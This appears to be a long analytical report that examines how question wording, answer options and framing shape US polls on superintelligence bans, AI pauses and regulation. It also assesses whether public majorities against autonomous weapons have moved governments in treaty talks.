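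Respondents also read, in the description of superhuman AI, that many AI researchers think the transition from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks. Many do think so, but Bryson Gillette did not mention those who expect a slower transition. The forecast may not have persuaded many respondents, since few thought that expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI.

Respondents saw strong reasons on both sides. For superhuman AI, 67% considered solving major scientific challenges a good reason to develop it, and 59% said the same of competing with other countries. But 66% considered human extinction a good reason not to develop it, and 66% said the same of AI becoming impossible to control. The other four risks scored between 61% and 65%. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025)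 announced that respondents had cited "replacement" and "extinction" as their top reasons, but the scores are too close for the ranking to mean much.

The format may have confused some people. Taken literally, the results mean that 23% of respondents thought the possible extinction of humanity was a *bad* reason not to develop superhuman AI. Some may have believed the risk was too remote to count. Others probably misread the double negative, or ticked "bad" to mean that extinction would be bad. If people did misread the question in these ways, the survey understates their concern about the risks.

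### The knowledge quiz

The Future of Life Institute also reported that people who know more about AI want tighter safeguards. Among those with high quiz scores, 72% opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% of those with low scores. A campaign can use this result to counter the accusation that only people who know little about AI are afraid of it.

However, the quiz partly measured how dangerous people already thought AI was. The answers it counted as correct included that AI can already deceive humans and that it can already act to prevent people from shutting it down. Fewer than half of respondents got either one right. Both answers have evidence behind them, but people who believe them are likely to worry about AI as a result, so the link between high scores and caution is partly due to the choice of questions.

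People's own assessments of their knowledge suggest the opposite. Supporters of developing superhuman AI were much more likely than others to claim advanced or expert knowledge, and 42% of them used AI tools every day. Among those opposed, 55% said they had only basic knowledge of AI or none. Self-assessment is also an imperfect measure, because confident people may overrate their knowledge. The poll therefore doesn't establish whether knowledge makes people more cautious.

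### What the 64% contains

The main question was how developers should proceed with each kind of AI. Bryson Gillette sorted respondents by their answers into "bought in", "not bought in" and "ambiguous". The table combines the figures that the firm, the institute and the press published. The shares for normal business processes and for no clear answer were calculated by subtraction from those figures, so they could be off by about a point.

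| Answer | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Only after confirming that it is safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| "Ambiguous" | 22% | 16% |
| Through normal business processes | about 12% | about 11% |
| As quickly as possible | 5% | 5% |
| No clear answer | about 4% | about 4% |

The 64% in the headlines adds the first two rows for superhuman AI. Both groups reject development under present conditions, so adding them is fair if the claim is that most Americans don't want anyone to build superhuman AI *yet*. But the 30% would keep a ban whatever scientists discovered, while the 34% would drop their objection once they were satisfied that the technology was safe. If a company convinced the 34%, about half the public would accept development (34 + 16 = 50%), before counting anyone from the ambiguous group.

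The question also asked what *should* happen to the technology, and the published answers don't mention a law. Someone who chose "only after confirming" may have wanted Congress to ban development in the meantime, or may have thought that companies should hold back voluntarily. The answers also don't cover what the US should do if China went ahead, which could matter to the 59% who considered foreign competition a good reason to develop superhuman AI.

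Hardin's press release described the result differently from Bryson Gillette's summary of the survey. In the summary, development depends on confirmation that the technology "can be controlled and made safe", but it is not specified who would confirm this. According to the press release, 64% did not want superintelligence "until there is scientific agreement" on its safety. This wording adds scientists and omits the people who said never. It also matches the first condition in the institute's Statement on Superintelligence, a "broad scientific consensus". The answer option itself may have mentioned scientists, since the slides only paraphrase it. Respondents did favour scientific organisations when asked who should decide on advanced AI.

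A second 64% appears in the institute's summary. In a separate part of the survey, people rated several approaches to advanced AI one at a time, and 64% supported an "immediate pause" until developers prove that it is safe. The match is a coincidence, and the two groups are not necessarily the same people. If 64% gave one answer and 64% gave the other, the smallest possible overlap is

$$64 + 64 - 100 = 28\%$$

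The real overlap is probably much larger, but the published results don't include it.

People could support as many of these approaches as they liked. "Slow, heavily regulated" development had 73% support and 12% opposition, and about as many people wanted AI regulated like pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing. The institute featured all of these results. It did not mention that regulating AI "like software" was the third most popular approach, ahead of the pause, which means it had at least 64% support. US regulators rarely have to approve software before a company releases it, so many respondents must have supported both strict rules and fairly light ones. This may be partly due to acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a survey proposes.

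### How 5% became 95%

The press release's most striking line came from Max Tegmark, the institute's president and a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology: "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". Nobody had asked Americans about a race. The figure is everyone who did not choose "as quickly as possible":

$$30 + 34 + 16 + 11 + 4 = 95\%$$

Only the first two numbers represent people who wanted to hold back superhuman AI. The 16% were "ambiguous", and the 4% probably weren't sure. The 11% were content for companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business processes. This group is the hardest to reconcile with Tegmark's line, because the institute describes the leading AI companies' normal business as a race, so by its own account these respondents accept a race.

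The institute used the 5% in another way too, as the share of Americans who support "the current status quo of unregulated development". But someone who is happy with the status quo might well have chosen normal business processes, which would make the figure about 16%. People also had a chance to rate "unrestricted development" directly when they judged the different approaches. Of those with low quiz scores, who made up 15% of the sample, 39% supported it. That small group alone amounts to

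$$0.15 \times 0.39 = 0.059$$

or 5.9% of all respondents. Support was also 39% among people who use AI every day and 52% among those who work in AI, so the total must have been well above 5%.

A more accurate summary would compare the 64% who opposed development under current conditions with the 16% who accepted it. The institute's side would still lead by four to one, so the institute had little need to exaggerate its support.

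### Releasing the poll with the statement

The institute published its summary of the poll on 19 October 2025, and news of the Statement on Superintelligence followed on 22 October. The press release covered both, and its title mentioned prominent signatories and a poll showing that "Americans Don't Want It". The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Trump ally Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. They gave journalists a story, but critics could have called a list of celebrities and scientists elitist. The poll made the cause look popular.

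The poll's wording was also close to the statement's other condition, "strong public buy-in". Bryson Gillette classed 16% of Americans as "bought in" on superhuman AI, but the statement doesn't define how much buy-in would be strong enough. The firm also counted people who would welcome superhuman AI after proof of its safety as "not bought in". That is a sensible way to describe opinion today, but a poor guide to how the public would react if scientists ever met the statement's first condition.

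Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, made the broadest claim about the result. He complained that AI developers had never asked "humanity" whether their plans were acceptable, and added: "We did – and they think it's unacceptable." The institute had surveyed only 2,000 adults in one country, whereas the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had results from 28 countries when it spoke of global opinion.

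Reporters mostly repeated the figures as they received them. Nolan (2025), in the *Fortune* article *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*, gave the 5%, 64% and 73% figures and quoted Tegmark's 95% without explaining where it came from. She reported that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is "provably safe and controllable", but did not mention that nearly half of that group had said it should never be developed.

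Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported the main result more precisely than *Fortune* did. It gave the 30% and the 34% separately and put the 30% in its subheading, although it also repeated that just 5% favoured unregulated development. Transformer disclosed that the Future of Life Institute is a donor to its publisher. Neither article named Bryson Gillette or gave the sample size.

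### Was it the first survey of its kind?

The Future of Life Institute wrote that, to its knowledge, this was the "first public large-scale survey" specifically about American attitudes to developing AGI and superintelligence, but earlier surveys had asked about the subject. Two years before, Pauketat and colleagues had asked 1,099 Americans about banning smarter-than-human AI, in a survey that also covered subjects such as the treatment of AI systems and uploading minds to computers. Zhang's survey, seven years before the institute's, had the same number of respondents, 2,000, and asked whether they supported developing machines that outperform people at most work.

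The claim might be true if it means the first large US survey devoted mainly to AGI and superintelligence. The institute's poll was much more detailed than the earlier ones, with separate definitions for two levels of AI and a choice between "never" and "not yet". The AIMS respondents had no such choice, so the results don't show how many of the 63% who backed a ban in 2023 wanted it to be permanent.

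## How much do the superintelligence results depend on wording?

The evidence on how much wording affects support for holding back superintelligence is rougher than the evidence for killer robots, where researchers gave random groups different descriptions of the same weapon. For AI, most comparisons are between separate polls that differ in sample and date as well as wording. It is fairly clear, though, that adding a counterargument has reduced support for caution only slightly, while offering a moderate alternative to a ban can cut support for the ban by more than half.

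### Questions that argue a case

A pollster can lead respondents by presenting a disputed claim as a fact. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, polled 1,007 likely US voters. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording. One item stated that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and that Congress should make sure somebody addresses it, and 84% agreed. A voter who doubted the risk but didn't mind Congress looking into it had no accurate answer.

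Rival polls on a California bill suggest how far one-sided wording can move a result. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. That July, the AI Policy Institute described the bill to Californian voters in terms of safety tests and liability for catastrophes, and found 59% in favour and 20% against. The California Chamber of Commerce, a business group that opposed the bill, told people it would create a new state agency, expose small start-ups to huge fines and perhaps drive companies out of California. Its poll found 28% in favour and 46% against. The warning about start-ups was misleading, because the bill mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train.

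Each side described the bill in terms that suited it, so neither poll shows what voters would think after hearing both cases. The AI Policy Institute reportedly drafted the question for another poll, in August, with Dean Ball, a policy analyst who opposed the bill. Supporters still outnumbered opponents by more than two to one. If Ball did help draft the question, this poll is better evidence than the other two, because a critic had a chance to make the opposing case properly.

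In March 2026 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank whose donors have included Google, Microsoft and Amazon, published *Polling as Propaganda*, an angry attack on an AI poll. It accused Blue Rose Research, a firm that works for Democrats, of presenting message testing as a survey of opinion. Respondents had to choose between helping American workers, even if that limited tech companies' profits, and giving those companies incentives, even if they profited "while eliminating jobs". 64% agreed with another item, which described an economy "already rigged for the elite". Blue Rose also tested a political advertisement claiming that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years.

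These are reasonable objections to questions about jobs and profits, but they have little bearing on the superintelligence polls. The Blue Rose report did find that 69% of Americans thought superintelligent AI would be "mostly harmful". ITIF dismissed this as a "science-fiction hypothetical" and would have preferred a headline about the nearly even split between optimists (44%) and pessimists (41%) on AI's future. This is a complaint about emphasis, and ITIF didn't identify anything wrong with the superintelligence question. People can be hopeful about AI in general while fearing a much more powerful kind.

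Campaigners' preambles have usually been milder than the Chamber of Commerce's, but the pause polls of April 2023 show how much even a mild one can affect answers. YouGov's polls that month found around 60% support for a pause. Rethink Priorities toned down YouGov's question and added an opposing view, to reduce the pressure on respondents to give the answer the pollster seems to want (demand effects). It found 51% in favour and 25% against.

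The counterargument probably wasn't the main reason for the difference. One of YouGov's own three versions also contained a short statement of opposition, and there 60% supported the pause and 21% opposed it, much the same as in the other two. A more likely reason is that Rethink Priorities offered a neutral answer, which a fifth of its respondents chose. Leaving out everybody who didn't take a side, support was

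$$\frac{51}{51+25} = 67\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{60}{60+21} = 74\%$$

in the two polls. The remaining gap of 7 points could come from the wording, or from the fact that Rethink Priorities recruited its sample on a different platform.

### Terms that people fill in for themselves

Short descriptions of AI may affect answers more than arguments do. In January 2023 Monmouth University described AI as "computers that can think for themselves" and asked Americans whether it would do more harm or good. Only 9% expected more good and 41% expected more harm. Three months later Rethink Priorities asked a similar question without that phrase, and 48% expected more good and 31% more harm. Rethink Priorities suspected that Monmouth's description had made people imagine hostile machines, but its own question also offered more answers on either side of the midpoint, which could have drawn people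 out of the neutral group.

A second comparison between the same two polls suggests that wording does not explain every difference between them. Monmouth and Rethink Priorities both asked, in almost the same words, whether a federal agency should regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Monmouth found 55% in favour and Rethink Priorities found 70%. A 15-point gap between nearly identical questions means that who answered, and when, can matter as much as the wording.

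Answers also depend on whether the question sets a time limit. When YouGov asked how likely AI was to end the human race, without giving a date, 44% considered it at least somewhat likely. When Rethink Priorities asked about specific periods, 22% considered extinction from AI at least moderately likely in the next 50 years, and 9% in the next ten. Campaigners who quote the undated figure may be counting people who were thinking about the distant future.

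Undefined terms are a serious weakness in the British polls and in the Sentience Institute's survey, where "smarter than humans" could mean anything from a good chess program to a machine that runs the world. The Future of Life Institute's poll is much less open to this criticism because Bryson Gillette described both expert-level and superhuman AI at some length. Many more respondents wanted a permanent halt to superhuman AI than to expert-level AI, whereas people who ignored the definitions would have given about the same answer for both.

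### Opinions formed during the interview

Many people who answer questions about superintelligence have probably never considered it before. Rethink Priorities worried that it might therefore be collecting "pseudo-opinions" (non-attitudes). It also found that 72% of Americans worried only a little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. YouGov had found 46% at least somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race, but Rethink Priorities pointed out that people may have been rating how bad extinction would be rather than how anxious they felt.

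One way to look for non-attitudes, the answers of people with no real opinion, is to offer a "not sure" option. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% chose "too quickly", 19% "about the right pace", 2% "too slowly" and 16% "not sure". That autumn AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, reported results for a similar question. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, give them as 64% "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", which leaves only about 1% for any other answer.

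The share worried about the pace was almost the same in both polls. If unsure people had been adding to that majority, it should have been noticeably larger in the AP-NORC poll. They seem to have chosen the other two answers instead, which together rose from 21% to 35%. Opinion may also have changed in the months between the polls, but the comparison is some evidence that the unease about speed is real.

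A view on speed requires much less knowledge than a view on banning a technology that doesn't exist yet. Among the people in the Future of Life Institute's poll who opposed developing superhuman AI under present conditions, 27% had never used an AI tool. Their answers may well be uninformed on technical matters, but opposition can also rest on a value, such as wanting people to stay in charge, which somebody can hold firmly without ever having used a chatbot. The polls can't separate people who hold such a value from those who were guessing.

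### Agreeing with everything

Acquiescence is easiest to see in the part of the Future of Life Institute's poll that asked people to rate approaches to AI one at a time. Among respondents who worked in AI and machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development. Yet the approach with the most support in that group was slow, heavily regulated development, followed by regulating AI like software and like pharmaceuticals. Those three must each have had at least 52% support, so the average AI worker backed at least two of four approaches that are hard to combine:

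$$4 \times 52\% = 208\%$$

The group was probably small, and some of its members may have wanted free research but strict rules for products. The answers from people with low scores on the knowledge quiz are harder to reconcile. In that group, 39% supported unrestricted development, while an immediate pause was the second most popular approach. They were less likely than high scorers to accept most of the reasons for *and* against superhuman AI, so they weren't simply agreeing with everything. Only 48% considered human extinction a good reason not to develop it, compared with 79% of high scorers. Some may have been tired or careless, which leads to contradictory answers just as politeness does.

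The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland found a similar tendency with a more careful method. In the summer of 2025, it gave 1,202 adults background information and then ten arguments, alternately for and against a rule that AI must pass tests before anyone uses it for decisions on matters such as loans, jobs or medical care. The program's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 83% found the first argument for the rule convincing and 60% found the first argument against it convincing, so at least 43% found both convincing (83 + 60 − 100).

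The two sides' arguments differed more clearly in how many people found them *very* convincing. Between 33% and 47% gave each supporting argument that rating, but only 19% to 25% gave it to each opposing one. In the end, 79% favoured the rule and 20% opposed it. The survey had no group that answered without reading the arguments, so it can't show whether they changed anyone's mind. It does show that a large majority can still favour regulation after a fairly thorough debate, even when the last argument they read is against it.

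The survey presented arguments for and against a treaty prohibiting autonomous weapons, but it did not cover a pause or ban on superintelligence. The arguments against the treaty included claims that autonomous weapons would be more accurate and kill fewer civilians, and that countries outside the treaty would gain an advantage. Most people found these arguments convincing, but 74% still wanted the United States to work for the treaty. This partly fills a gap left by the drone experiments, which measured views on using such weapons rather than on banning them. The result may slightly overstate support for the treaty, because the final argument before the vote was for "the side of caution" and people had no "not sure" option.

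Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever is proposed, cannot explain the main finding of the Future of Life Institute's poll, because people had to choose a single answer on how developers should proceed. The other 64%, for an immediate pause, is much more doubtful because it came from the separate ratings. The same goes for the AI Policy Institute's finding that 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. People had only that statement to consider, and disagreeing with it sounds reckless.

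### Costs that the questions leave out

A ban on superintelligence might delay cures for diseases or hand the lead to China, and a question that mentions neither makes restraint look free. Several pollsters have attached a price to caution, and majorities usually accepted it:

- Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that 77% wanted companies to create AI slowly and get it right even if that delayed breakthroughs. The other 23% wanted faster progress, even with mistakes.
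- Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten registered voters preferred a careful approach to managing risks, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.
- In September 2026, 86% of Americans supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Only 9% were opposed.

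The drawbacks mentioned in these questions were fairly mild. "Slowly" and "careful" are attractive words, and a delay to unnamed breakthroughs is easier to accept than a delay to a cancer treatment. The AI Policy Institute stated the China problem more bluntly when it asked about safety standards shared with other countries. Voters read that agreements could slow American progress "while adversaries like China continue developing AI without restrictions". Support was 55%, the lowest for any safety measure in the institute's report, and 26% were opposed. The institute didn't ask the question without the warning, so the low support may be due to distrust of international agreements in general rather than to the warning.

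Still, China doesn't seem to dominate how Americans think about AI. In the AP-NORC poll, people rated how important various goals should be for the government. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, highlights that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. Slightly under half rated competing with China as highly important. People could call every goal important, so acquiescence may have raised all the figures, but it doesn't explain the large gap between these two goals.

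None of these results shows that people would accept the drawbacks of a ban. Someone who is happy to wait two years for a safer product might refuse to give up superintelligence for good, or to give it up while another country builds it.

### Adding a middle option

The largest shifts occur when people can choose something between a ban and no rules at all. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute offered voters three policies, two at a time:

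- **No regulation:** the law would hold users responsible for illegal activity, and AI companies would face no new rules.
- **Guardrails:** companies would have to build in safety and security measures, including ones to stop AI from helping to make bioweapons or evading human control.
- **A temporary ban:** nobody could legally build AI more powerful than today's until research had proved such systems safe.

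Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. When the choice was between the ban and guardrails, they preferred guardrails by 66% to 21%. The published results suggest that the same people answered both questions. If so, at least 42% of voters chose the ban over no regulation but not over guardrails. Those answers are consistent, because someone who likes guardrails best and no regulation least would give both. A campaign could therefore announce that nearly two-thirds of voters wanted a ban or that about a fifth did, depending on which result it published.

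AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) sensibly interprets the first result as "a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition", but it is less reliable about its own method. It says the central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached", but the three descriptions contain no arguments against regulation and don't mention innovation, lost benefits or foreign rivals. The guardrails option was also described as dealing with the most frightening risks, with no mention that the measures might fail. Campaigners give that possibility as their main reason for wanting a ban.

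The institute also reported that support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight "framings". Most of these were different policies, such as testing for national security risks and government-led standards, rather than different wordings of one policy. The range shows that many kinds of oversight are popular, but it is little evidence of how much wording affects the answers to any single question.

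Independent polls found the same preference for a middle course. Quinnipiac University pays for its own surveys (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) and has no position on superintelligence to promote. Its September poll gave people four options for what US companies should do. Slowing down was the most popular, with 47%, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until somebody could evaluate its safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published twelve days earlier, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

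Both polls came out when the news was unusually favourable to campaigners, with recent warnings about rogue AI agents and even leaders of AI companies calling for a slowdown. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, so more than half of them must have chosen something milder than stopping. 52% were more worried about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting by themselves. People in the larger group may see more point in rules on use than in a halt to development.

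The table compares the main results. Only the two AI Policy Institute comparisons appear to involve the same respondents, so some of the difference in the other rows may be due to the sample or the date.

| Subject | One version | Another version | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's | 63% when the alternative is no regulation (AI Policy Institute) | 21% when the alternative is guardrails (AI Policy Institute) | −42 |
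| Halt until safety is established | 64% when rated by itself (Bryson Gillette) | 30% as one of four options (Quinnipiac University Poll) | −34 |
| SB 1047 | 59% after a description of safety tests and liability | 28% after warnings about fines and companies leaving | −31 |
| Ban on local data centres | 57% when the alternative is centres without AI rules (AI Policy Institute) | 38% when the alternative is centres with guardrails (AI Policy Institute) | −19 |
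| Six-month pause | 60% with an opposing statement (YouGov) | 51% with an opposing view and a neutral answer (Rethink Priorities) | −9 |
| AI is developing too fast | 63% with a "not sure" answer (Pew Research Center) | 64% with almost no unsure answers (AP-NORC) | +1 |
| Tests before AI makes important decisions | 79% after five arguments on each side (Program for Public Consultation) | No second version | Unknown |

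### Which majorities hold up

Support for slower, more tightly regulated AI appears consistently in polls by campaigners, news organisations and universities, whether or not the questions include arguments, and even when they mention a drawback. A survey in February and March 2026 by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania also found that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Biased wording is very unlikely to explain all of these results.

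Support for a six-month pause is weaker. With the more cautious wording, it fell to about half of Americans, though supporters still outnumbered opponents by two to one. Majorities for a ban or an indefinite halt depend much more on the options offered. They are large when the only alternative is to leave companies alone, and they disappear when people can choose strict rules or a slower pace.

The AI Policy Institute and Quinnipiac polls don't settle how people feel about banning superintelligence in particular, because both asked about something much broader than the prohibition the Future of Life Institute wants. The AI Policy Institute's ban covered anything more powerful than today's AI, which would include the next version of an ordinary chatbot, and Quinnipiac asked about "powerful AI systems". Someone could choose guardrails for next year's models and still want nobody to build a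 machine that outsmarts all of humanity. The Future of Life Institute's own single-choice question is the best evidence that many Americans think this way, but about half of its 64% would accept superhuman AI once they were satisfied that it was safe.

A survey experiment could measure the effect of wording fairly cheaply. Pollsters would describe superintelligence to everyone in the same way, then ask a random half of the sample to choose between a ban and no regulation, and the other half to choose between a ban and strict licensing. Within each half, some people would also read about the benefits a ban might delay and the risk that China would not take part, while others would read about the chance that licensing would fail.

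## Has majority opposition moved governments on killer robots?

Many more governments support binding rules on autonomous weapons now than when Ipsos first asked the public about them in 2017, but states still haven't agreed to negotiate a treaty. Polls may have helped to win over a few governments, though the evidence is thin. A country's weapons programmes predict its position much better than the size of the majority against the weapons.

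### Twelve years of talks

CCW members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch, and Russia blocked the proposal that November. By the autumn of 2021 most members wanted a new treaty, Human Rights Watch (2021) reported, but the consensus rule still allowed a minority to block one. In 2023 members agreed only to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which meant listing what an agreement might contain without deciding whether it would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the work from 2024 and produced a draft that diplomats call the rolling text.

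Supporters of a treaty also turned to the UN General Assembly, where no single state can block a resolution. Austria put forward resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023, 2024 and 2025. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on these resolutions before the full Assembly does.

| Year | First Committee (for, against, abstaining) | Full Assembly (for, against, abstaining) | Voted against |
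|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152 for | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia (in committee) |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States (in the full Assembly) |

The 2023 figures come from the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023) and *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. The 2024 figures come from Human Rights Watch (2024) and the roll call in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). The 2025 figures come from Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) and the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. In autumn 2026 the committee passed another resolution with 163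 votes in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

Support for a treaty is weaker than these votes suggest, because the resolutions proposed only small steps. The first requested a report from the UN Secretary-General, and the second set up informal consultations in New York, which 96 states attended in May 2025. The third encouraged CCW members to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiations". Stop Killer Robots found it "extremely disappointing" that the text did not call for negotiations straight away. Britain, South Korea and the United States voted for the 2024 resolution even though they opposed a treaty.

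A better measure is the number of states that say they want binding rules. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), from the Campaign's monitoring project, puts it at 130. In November 2019 Human Rights Watch counted 30, but those states were calling for a ban. Campaigners now seek a mixture of prohibitions and regulations, which is easier for a government to accept. Some of the growth from 30 to 130 therefore comes from counting support for a different demand, much as rewording a poll question can change the result.

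A narrower count, of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, rose from 46 at the end of 2025 to 76 by September 2026. The 76 include 70 of the 128 CCW members. Automated Decision Research notes that some of the 76 had not explicitly backed a legal instrument.

### The decision of November 2026

The CCW's Review Conference in Geneva that November was the best opportunity in years to start negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written by a reporter for Lex International, the group behind the 2024 Ipsos poll, describes how the proposal was weakened. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, its main terms were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording. At about two on Saturday morning, 21 November, delegates were considering a proposal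 to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", with no decision on whether it would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both were gone.

Under the final text, a group of government experts is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. States will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. JURIST reports that the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference defended this mandate as a "significant step forward", while the Campaign called it diluted. The mandate goes somewhat further than the 2023 one, which covered only the elements of an instrument, but Russia and the United States can still veto the result.

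The consensus rule doesn't fully explain why there is no treaty. Stop Killer Robots pointed out in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) that under Article 8 of the CCW, a negotiating conference must be held if a majority of members (at least 65) agree to a written proposal. Seventy members had said they were ready to negotiate. States had also written the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions outside the CCW after talks there failed. Human Rights Watch had urged governments in 2019 to find a new forum by 2021.

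Governments that favour a treaty had a sensible reason to hesitate, because a treaty without Russia and the United States would not cover many of the most advanced weapons. But these governments have so far done less than the rules allow, even though their stated views match their publics'.

### Officials who appeal to the public

The first test of influence is whether officials cite polls when they explain their positions. Several officials have used language similar to the Campaign's. In 2018 the African Group, which represents 54 states, said that handing life-or-death decisions to machines was "against public conscience". Brazil, Chile and Mexico appealed to human dignity in 2021, and Indonesia said in 2022 that "machines should not kill people". All these statements appear in *The Political Landscape* (2025), a guide to national positions on a website run by the Future of Life Institute.

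None of those statements, as quoted there, mentions a survey. The African Group could hardly have relied on polls of its own citizens, because South Africa was the only African country that Ipsos surveyed in 2018. The group seems more likely to have taken the phrase from the Martens Clause. But a handful of quotations can't show how often diplomats have cited polls over twelve years.

Public opinion is more likely to sway parliaments, because their members answer to voters. In 2018, Belgium's parliament passed a resolution in favour of a ban, and a poll found that 60% of Belgians wanted their country to back one. But in November 2019 Human Rights Watch still listed Belgium among the governments that were not working for new law. The poll may have helped to persuade parliament, but neither the poll nor the resolution moved the government quickly.

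Canada came closer to the pattern campaigners hope for. Mines Action Canada had used the 2017 Ipsos result to press the government, and Canadian opposition to the weapons reached 60% in the next survey. In 2019 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau instructed the foreign minister to promote international efforts to ban them. The polls may have contributed, but so may years of ordinary lobbying. The instruction had limited effect. According to *The Political Landscape*, Canada had still not declared an official position by April 2025.

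### The ten governments polled in 2019

The second test, whether positions change after a poll, works best for the ten European countries in the Campaign's YouGov survey. In November 2019 none of their governments was working for new international law. By the end of 2025 nine had said they were ready to move towards negotiations on the rolling text, and the tenth, the Netherlands, was chairing the talks.

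| Country | Wanted a ban in 2019 | Later steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 81% | Joined the statement of September 2025; helped to lead the push for a binding protocol in 2026 |
| Netherlands | 80% | Ministers backed a CCW protocol in 2022; chaired the talks from 2024 |
| Hungary | 78% | Joined in November 2025 |
| Spain | 77% | Joined in September 2025 |
| Italy | 75% | Joined in September 2025 |
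| Norway | 72% | Joined in September 2025 |
| Switzerland | 72% | Joined in September 2025; presided over the 2026 conference |
| Belgium | 71% | Joined in September 2025; helped to lead the push for a binding protocol in 2026 |
| Germany | 69% | Coalition agreement called for a ban in 2021; joined in September 2025 |
| Finland | 60% | Joined in September 2025 |

In September 2025, Brazil delivered a statement for 42 states, which Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025* lists. The signatories were ready to negotiate "an instrument", which could be non-binding. Joining the statement was a real change from 2019, but a smaller one than supporting the ban YouGov had asked about.

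The delay makes it hard to credit the poll with the change. Germany's commitment came two years later, in a new government's programme, and most of the others took nearly six years. In that time the war in Ukraine made drone use routine, AI improved greatly, and the CCW produced a text that governments could examine. Any of these could explain the change better than a 2019 survey.

Bulgaria, Denmark, Iceland, Luxembourg, Portugal and Slovenia joined the same statement, though none of them was in the YouGov poll or the 2018 Ipsos survey. If the polls had been the main cause, these countries should have lagged behind. The ten countries in the YouGov poll also didn't join in order of public support for a ban. Hungary had the third-largest majority for one but was the last of the nine that joined, while Finland had the smallest and joined with the first group.

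The polls could still have played a smaller role. For example, a sympathetic official in Dublin or Brussels may have used them to persuade colleagues that the public would approve. But the pattern looks much more like European governments moving together than each responding to its own voters.

### Do larger majorities go with stronger action?

The third test compares countries. The next table shows public opposition in the 2018 Ipsos survey alongside each government's position and its vote in the General Assembly in 2024, the most recent year with a full roll call. The positions come mainly from *The Political Landscape*, which listed twelve states opposed to a binding treaty in April 2025.

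| Country | Public opposed to use, 2018 | Government's position | Vote in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 78% | Against new international law | Abstained |
| South Korea | 74% | Against a binding treaty | For |
| Hungary | 74% | Ready to negotiate an instrument | For |
| Belgium | 63% | Leading supporter of a binding protocol | For |
| Poland | 62% | Against a binding treaty | Abstained |
| China | 60% | For a ban, with a very narrow definition | Abstained |
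| Russia | 59% | Against a binding treaty | Against |
| Britain | 54% | Against a binding treaty | For |
| United States | 52% | Against a binding treaty | For |
| Brazil | 46% | Leading supporter of a binding protocol | For |
| Israel | 41% | Against a binding treaty | Abstained |
| India | 37% | Against a binding treaty | Abstained |

South Korea and Hungary had equally large majorities against the weapons, and Belgium and Poland had nearly equal ones, yet the governments in each pair ended up on opposite sides. Brazil proposed negotiations in 2018, when fewer than half of Brazilians told Ipsos they opposed the weapons.

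Across the 26 countries surveyed, however, public opinion and government positions are linked. Nine of the countries were on the list of states opposed to a treaty: Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Poland, Russia, South Korea and the United States. On average, 54% of the public in those nine opposed the weapons, compared with 65% in the other 17. The 11-point gap is unlikely to be due to sampling error.

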